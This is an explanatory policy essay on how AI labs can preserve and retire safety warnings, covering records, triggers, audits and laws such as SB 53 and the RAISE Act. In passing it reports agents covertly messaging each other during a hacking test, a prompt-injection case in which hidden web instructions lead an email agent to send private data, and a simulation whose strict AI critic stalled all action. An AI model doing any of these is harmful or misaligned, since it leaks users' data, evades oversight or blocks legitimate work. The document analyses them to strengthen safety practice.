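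AI labs could copy the exercise with little effort. For example, OpenAI could disguise the June 2026 alert about agents using a message board during a hacking test, and ask new on-call staff whether they would stop the test. If it told only half of them that another team had seen such a board in May, it could measure how much missing that message affected their decisions. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised exercises to check that staff were ready for incidents such as the theft of a model, but it has published little about what the exercises involve.

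### Checks that need no memory

A safeguard built into equipment can keep working after everyone has forgotten the lesson behind it. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on accidents in complex systems, argues that the most effective approaches to safety use design to remove a hazard or make it much less likely. It gives the example of plugs that fit only the right sockets. Programmers do something similar when they fix a fault and write a regression test, which fails if the fault returns.

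In the invented case, an AI developer's new head of infrastructure deleted a checklist line that banned live passwords in tests. A program could have enforced the ban by scanning each test environment and blocking it from starting if it contained a live password. To remove the ban, the new head would then have had to switch off a working control, and the program's error message could have linked to the memo that explained the danger. OpenAI's automatic detection of graded reasoning is a real check of this kind.

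A check can miss an error if it tests the wrong thing. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by Nancy Leveson, describes how the US military lost a Milstar satellite in 1999. An engineer needed a file of constants that colleagues had prepared more than a year earlier, found it missing, and typed several values in by hand, entering −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Quality staff had rated this step as low risk because it had never caused trouble, and they checked only that the approval form had the right signatures. On launch day another engineer noticed odd readings and ran a software check, which found nothing wrong because it used default constants instead of the ones on board.

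Exemptions can also defeat a check without anyone noticing, as happened with Anthropic's biology filters. Staff would probably have found the gap within days if they had tested every route daily with a harmless dummy request that the filter should block.

The most common failure may be that someone removes a check because it gets in the way. Kletz's *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) has two rules for preventing this. First, every instruction and standard should include a note on the reason for it, which ICI's engineers had advised in 1976, and accounts of accidents that following it would have prevented. Second, nobody should remove equipment before they know why it is there, or abandon a procedure before they know why the company adopted it. For the password scanner, a two-line code comment would be enough, with the finding that agents had used live passwords in 2 of 40 trials and the name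 of the team to ask.

Applied strictly, Kletz's second rule could make an organisation keep a pointless check for ever if nobody can find out why it exists. A lab could limit the search for the reason to a few days, then treat removing the check as a new risk decision. The lab would ask what the check might have been preventing, remove it in one place first, and keep it ready to restore.

### Records that say when to look again

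A check keeps enforcing a decision after the decision has become wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990 to address this problem. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose signposts, which are events that would show it was starting to fail. They also decide how to help keep the assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails. Dynamic safety cases apply a similar idea to safety arguments.

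Many software teams keep decision records, short files listing what the team decided, why, and what it expected to happen. When a later decision replaces an old one, the team marks the old record and links it to the new one. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (Wedel, 2025) proposes software that would also store the options a team rejected and warn people when conditions no longer matched the team's assumptions. The proposal is a design without test results. RAND's method has been in use for decades, but there seems to be no controlled evidence that plans made with it turn out better.

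An AI developer could combine these ideas in a one-page record. The example below is for a hypothetical AI agent that reads web pages and writes emails for its users.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the agent on 1 December 2026, but require users to approve every email before it goes out |
| Claim | Without approval, instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent send a user's private data to a stranger |
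| Reason | On 200 test pages with hidden instructions, the agent tried to send private data 6 times; test users stopped all 6 emails |
| Rejected option | Using only an automatic filter, which missed 2 of the 6 |
| Assumption | Users read each email before approving it; in the trial they approved about 4 a day |
| Owner | Head of agent security, with the head of customer support as deputy |
| Trigger | A proposal to drop approval, a typical user approving more than 15 emails a day, or 12 or more successful attacks in the monthly test of 200 pages |
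| Expiry | 1 June 2027; users must go on approving emails until somebody completes a review, but nobody may cite this record to justify another release |

The owner is named by job title, so the duty passes to whoever holds the job next. The deputy works in another department in case a reorganisation breaks up the security team. After the expiry date, the lab no longer assumes its judgement still holds, but the approval rule stays in force. If the rule lapsed on the same date, a busy owner could remove a safeguard by missing a deadline.

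If the true success rate stays at 3%, a trigger of 12 successful attacks in a monthly test of 200 pages will raise a false alarm in just under 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate rises to 8%, the next test has an 88% chance of setting off the trigger. A trigger of 7 would catch smaller increases, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 39% of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

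Suppose that by March 2027 the agent has become popular and a typical user approves 25 emails a day, most of them within a second. The results of the monthly attack tests haven't changed, but the safeguard has stopped working because nobody reads the emails. The trigger on approvals requires the owner to reopen the record. The owner might decide to ask for approval only when an email goes to a new address, so that users see fewer requests and pay attention to them. The reasons for the change would go in the same record, where the next person could find them.

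Labs publish parts of such records, including the linked claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. No lab appears to have published a record with a named owner, a trigger and an expiry date.

### Pre-mortems and assigned dissent

The people who write a record can list only the assumptions they have noticed. The psychologist Gary Klein devised a method called the pre-mortem, in which a team about to approve a plan imagines that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. This lets people mention doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

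Klein and colleagues reported in 2010 that a pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That is an improvement only if they were overconfident. Advocates also cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain, but a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate. A pre-mortem draws on what participants already know, so to bring back older warnings, a lab could ask one of them to read the relevant records beforehand and present the warnings as possible causes of the imagined failure.

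Managers can also assign someone to argue against a decision. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than a devil's advocate did, perhaps because everyone knows the devil's advocate is acting. A lab may do better to find someone who really disagrees and give them time to prepare. Anthropic did something close to assigning dissent when it published its first sabotage risk report with a critical review by its own staff.

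### Can AI systems hold the memory?

An AI assistant could take minutes to search an archive that a NASA official spent two weeks searching. Bell's *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned* (2024), a conference presentation from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, was meant to start a discussion of the pros and cons of using AI this way. One of the most common causes of forgetting in a lab is that newcomers don't know a relevant memo exists, and such an assistant could fix that.

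In *Fading Memories*, the management scholars Gerlach and Lange (2026) describe a risk in relying on such systems. They point out that older software stores knowledge reliably because it follows fixed rules, while a machine learning model learns from past data and gets worse as the world changes, so people have to repair it. They argue that repeated cycles of use and repair can speed up the loss of the knowledge people need to make the repairs.

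*The AI knowledge trap*, a University of Passau paper, uses factory quality control as an example. Once a model inspects the products, experienced inspectors get out of practice or leave, and new staff never learn the job. When the model becomes outdated, fewer people can tell that it is wrong, and some will have picked up its mistakes. The argument is plausible but theoretical, since the study collected no new data.

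An AI assistant that searches old memos doesn't change them, but it may misjudge which ones matter. An assistant that had learned from past launches might not connect an old warning with a new kind of model, and staff who had stopped reading the archive would be unlikely to notice. A lab could test for this by choosing twenty old warnings that its experts know to be relevant to current work and checking how many the assistant finds. A lab that worries about its models deceiving it would also be unwise to let those models decide which warnings about them reach people.

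In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) ran a simulation in which AI systems wrote the lessons as well as read them. Language models played the staff of an invented technology company that had to choose its business in nine periods between 1990 and 2040. After each period, a model acting as judge added lessons to a shared "Playbook", and from then on every department had to cite or argue against one of these lessons.

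Ghosh ran the simulation four times. In three runs, the lessons were mostly about technology, markets and buyers, and the company changed its business at all eight opportunities. In the fourth, every lesson was about how to test an idea before committing to it, and the company changed its business only three times. The fourth run also had an unusually strict Red Team, a model assigned to attack every proposal. It set numerical conditions for stopping each project, and the board adopted them every time. The company ran small trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product. The judge gave it the highest average score for the periods that could be checked against history.

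Ghosh concludes that the content of its memory determined each company's character. But the cautious lessons and the strict critic appeared in the same run, so it's impossible to tell which of them made the company stop acting. The later runs probably also had access to the records of the first, and in each run one model played both the company and its judge. Ghosh acknowledges these limits and calls the runs exploratory. Still, they suggest that a lab whose AI agents write their own lessons should read them, because a memory containing only reasons to stop could be as harmful as one containing no such reasons.

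A common hindsight mistake also occurred in the simulation. For each of the first eight periods of the first run, the company's summary listed dissenters who had proved right, but nobody counted those who had been wrong.

### How to retire a warning

A lab that never discards a warning will eventually have too many to read. GAO found that once a lesson entered NASA's database, it stayed there indefinitely and nobody checked whether it was still relevant. One manager complained of having to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons" to find a few "jewels".

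Retiring stale warnings makes reviewers more likely to read the ones that still matter. Suppose a lab has 50 warnings on file, 10 of which still matter, and a reviewer has time to read 10 before a launch. If the reviewer picks at random, each important warning has a 20% chance of being read. If the lab first retires 30 of the 40 stale ones, the chance rises to 50%. Stale warnings also make the others less credible, since a reviewer who finds that the first five no longer apply may not read the sixth.

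*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) proposes a system for managing AI agents' memories that labs could adapt to keep earlier warnings in use. Each memory is active, dormant or retired. The agent doesn't normally use a dormant memory but can revive it if the relevant conditions return. Only people can bring back a retired memory. A person must approve each retirement, or a policy must allow it, and a ledger records every change with its reason and evidence. Yash and colleagues have not tested the system.

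This memory system would need two changes to handle warnings about danger. It scores memories partly on how useful and recent they are, so a warning about a rare disaster would seem useless for years and become dormant. It also requires more evidence to revive a memory than to suspend it, which makes sense for a sales technique. A lab should do the opposite with a warning by letting anyone revive it on a single credible sign and requiring the owner's approval to make it dormant.

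What should happen to a warning depends on why someone wants to retire it. Suppose the developer of the email agent redesigns it so that it can't read web pages while it has access to private data. Hidden instructions can then no longer cause the harm the warning describes, so the owner can make the warning dormant and revive it if anyone proposes combining the two abilities again. If staff instead discover that the original test was faulty, they should retire the warning but keep a note of the error, or someone may repeat the test and raise the same false alarm. If the only argument for retiring the warning is that no data has leaked for a year, it should stay active, since the approval rule may have prevented leaks.

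In each case, the owner should write down what the warning said, what has changed, who agreed and what would bring the warning back. The owner should also tell the teams that rely on it and decide separately whether to keep any checks that enforce it, because they may also guard against other dangers. At 20 minutes a record, one person could review all 50 warnings in about two working days.

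## Can laws, outside reviewers and public records remember for a lab?

A lab that reviews its old warnings voluntarily can stop whenever a launch runs late. Outsiders can make stopping harder by requiring the lab to keep records and give reasons, or by keeping their own copies. Since mid-2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules on what the largest AI developers must publish and keep. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to inform the public and regulators, so only parts of them help a lab remember its earlier warnings.

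### What developers must keep and explain

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

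The duty to keep records is narrow. Developers may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details in the documents they publish, but must then keep the blacked-out information for five years. The act does not require them to keep old versions of a framework online, or to keep the memos and test results behind a published summary. At ICI, twelve years passed between the propylene fire and the enclosed compressor house, so under a five-year rule the company could have thrown away its file on the fire in 1961, well before the compressor house.

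New York's RAISE Act has the same 30-day and five-year rules. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the original bill would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, including revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later readers need those superseded versions, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the bill's text and left this duty out. Developers must at least give the state the names of three contacts, so an official with a question about an old report should know whom to call.

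| Rule | Start date | When a safety framework changes | Records | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Redacted information for 5 years | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California; audit reports while a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
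| EU code of practice | Underlying rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Record how and why it changed, with a version number and date | Model documentation for 10 years after a model goes on the market | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

None of the state acts defines "justification." A developer has to defend its new text but doesn't have to quote or answer the old reasoning, so it could obey the law and still fail the second question of the retrieval test. It also isn't clear that the 30-day rule covers Anthropic's better-known scaling policy, because the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause from the scaling policy.

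The European code calls for more disclosure of developers' reasoning than state acts do. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to tell the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a trigger, which no state act requires. The public may see only a summary.

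The ten-year retention period comes from the code's transparency chapter, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026.

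### Auditors with restricted notebooks

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California and New York both considered doing so. A California Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, leaving time for enough AI auditors to go into business. New York's bill initially included outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

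The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the rationale for it. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. Such an assessment might record the kind of problem a former OpenAI employee complained about, that only one person with a safety role had any power.

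A series of these reports would give new employees a dated record written by someone other than their employer. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove material. The act requires only the developer to keep the complete report, and the state and the public get redacted versions. A new auditor would therefore have to ask the developer for the previous auditor's full findings.

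The audit also covers compliance, including whether a developer follows its own framework. If a developer weakens its framework in June, publishes a justification and follows the weaker version, it can pass the audit in December. The auditor has no duty to ask whether the earlier version was better.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord with four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check it, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

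The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

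The accord's board committee could do more than its auditor to keep warnings in use. Directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, so they may hear about a risk again after the staff who raised it have gone. That depends on the directors staying and on somebody showing them last year's report next to this year's.

### Catching a silent change

People with no legal power have caught several changes that companies did not announce. The Midas Project, an American non-profit, uses software to monitor AI companies' policy pages for edits. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary safety commitments it had made under President Biden. After TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The monitoring therefore led to a correction, although to a web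 page rather than to a decision about a model.

Public filings can serve the same purpose. American non-profits describe their mission in tax returns that anyone may read. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its return for 2024. There is no sign that OpenAI restored the word, but the change doesn't show that it cared less about safety.

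SB 53 gives trackers a firmer basis for comparison, because a developer must now follow its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods. The two sides would have had less to argue about if OpenAI had written the reason for the safeguards beside the rule.

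Outside groups that track changes to labs' documents are fragile too. Software can flag a deleted sentence, but someone has to recognise that it mattered, and a small group may depend on one or two people who can. OpenAI subpoenaed one such group, the Midas Project, in 2025 during OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, and the group's founder said the group then had trouble getting insurance.

Reviewers with inside access can find things that are never published. METR's questions exposed Anthropic's confusion about training on models' reasoning, and OpenAI revised its draft on accidental grading after Redwood Research criticised it. These are the best-documented cases of outside review changing what a lab understood or published. Neither review is known to have delayed a launch. A reviewer who returns each year can also compare a lab's new argument with its earlier one, if confidentiality rules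 allow the reviewer to keep it.

### Scorecards and incident databases

Scorecards compare labs at intervals, which makes a lapse easier to see. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, so the other companies had a specific omission to fix. But graders work largely from documents, so a lab can raise its grade by publishing more without changing its practice.

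The AI Incident Database, modelled on aviation's accident records, went online in 2020 and has catalogued more than a thousand cases of harm or near harm. Most of its entries come from news reports, however, so OpenAI's staff could not have learned from it in July 2026 about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. NASA's experience with its lessons database also suggests that busy engineers may not search one run by strangers. No published study appears to show a lab changing a decision because of an entry.

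State incident reports may contain better information, but few people will see them. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. It probably would not have covered an agent that left a message for another agent.

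From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of these incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. An engineer at another lab could learn from it that deception is becoming more common, but perhaps not which safeguard failed. The nuclear operators' institute is more useful here because it gives its members the specifics.

### Warnings whose authors have left

An employee who reports a danger to someone outside their team creates a second record of the warning. California law protects employees who do this if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts, including confidentiality agreements, to prevent such reports, but the law doesn't mention former employees.

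Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. (SB 53 already contains this, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois addition.) If an employee who reported a risk later resigns, several people outside their team should already know about the warning.

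Before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. If they had used the formal channel, directors should have seen their warning within three months, and the company would have had to keep reporting what it had done. Directors might have agreed with the executives, who put speed first, but their response would have been on the record, making it harder to claim later that nobody knew.

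The channel covers only part of what a lab might forget. To use it, employees must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A report that a chatbot flatters its users would be unlikely to meet that standard. The act also doesn't require directors to review old reports when circumstances change.

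Whistleblower protection also differs by state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while New York and Illinois bar private suits under their acts. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

A legislature's files can also preserve a warning. In 2024 a California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, the earlier bill that OpenAI opposed, quoted the "Right to Warn" letter by current and former AI company staff. The governor vetoed that bill, but anyone who studies the history of SB 53 can still find the letter's argument, even if its signatories have left AI.

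### What lawsuits preserve

Courts can force companies to produce documents that no safety law covers. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. In its public reply, OpenAI released an email that Ilya Sutskever had sent to Musk and others in January 2016. Sutskever argued that if AI improved in a sudden leap, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

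That email is relevant to the dispute over whether OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2 because it expected a sudden leap. Miles Brundage denies that this was the reason. He may still be right, because Sutskever wrote the email three years before GPT-2 and was discussing openness in general. But at least one founder had connected secrecy with a sudden leap, and outsiders might never have learned this without the lawsuit.

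Court filings later made public a 2017 email in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they feared a company structure that could give him sole control of AGI. But court filings are a poor archive, because each side picks documents that help it win, and a warning that helps neither side may stay in a lawyer's files. Once a case ends, companies may also delete the documents they had to keep for it.

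### What lawsuits discourage

People may avoid putting things in writing if they expect outsiders to read them. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He found that for years Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless the employees chose to save them, and had trained staff to avoid phrases that might look bad in an antitrust case. He was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, but did not penalise it for the missing chats.

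That case was about competition and doesn't show that Google's AI researchers left out safety warnings. General Motors provides closer evidence. In 2014 American regulators released a 2008 presentation in which the company told staff to avoid words such as "dangerous" and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". By then GM was recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which its compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. An engineer who searched old reports for "defect" would have missed those written according to the advice.

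Fear of leaks has a similar effect. Sutskever testified in the Musk case that he had used disappearing email to send OpenAI's independent directors a memo criticising Sam Altman, because he worried the memo would leak.

Whether a company gains by keeping quiet depends on how much a written warning helps. Suppose an accident would cost a lab $100 million, and a clear memo would lower its chance from 5% to 3%. If the accident happens anyway, the memo proves that the lab knew, and raises the damages by D million dollars. Writing it is worthwhile for the lab when

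0.03 × (100 + D) < 0.05 × 100

or when D is less than about 67. On these invented numbers, a lab should write the memo unless it expects the damages to rise by two-thirds of the cost of the accident. People outside the company would want the memo written in either case, because they bear much of the harm and none of the damages.

The lab's lawyers may disagree, because they deal with the memos that turn up in court but seldom hear about an accident that a memo prevented.

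Aviation has reduced this fear without giving up records. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and regulators generally don't punish people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The state AI acts offer less protection, because they exempt incident reports from public records requests but a court could still order a developer to hand over its own copy. Stronger protection would encourage franker writing, but it would also hide evidence from people whom a model had harmed.

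### Files that nobody has to open

Disclosure rules may produce two sets of reasoning, a careful one for publication and a franker one that staff share in conversation. Outsiders can check only the published version. They may not be able to see the government's reasoning either. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked the White House to publish its framework for overseeing advanced AI so that Congress could use it when writing laws.

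Under the retention rules, a lab can store every redacted page for five years without ever showing one to the person deciding on the next launch. The glassmaker Pilkington's unindexed storeroom had the same weakness. None of the three state acts requires a developer to consult an earlier risk assessment before making a new one.

An auditor could test for this without any new law if the lab agreed. The auditor would pick ten recent decisions to weaken a safeguard at random, then ask the staff who made each one to find the original reason for the safeguard and their answer to it. If the lab had failed to answer the original reason in one out of five such decisions, the ten would include at least one failure about 89% of the time. The accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and could include this test in the contracts.
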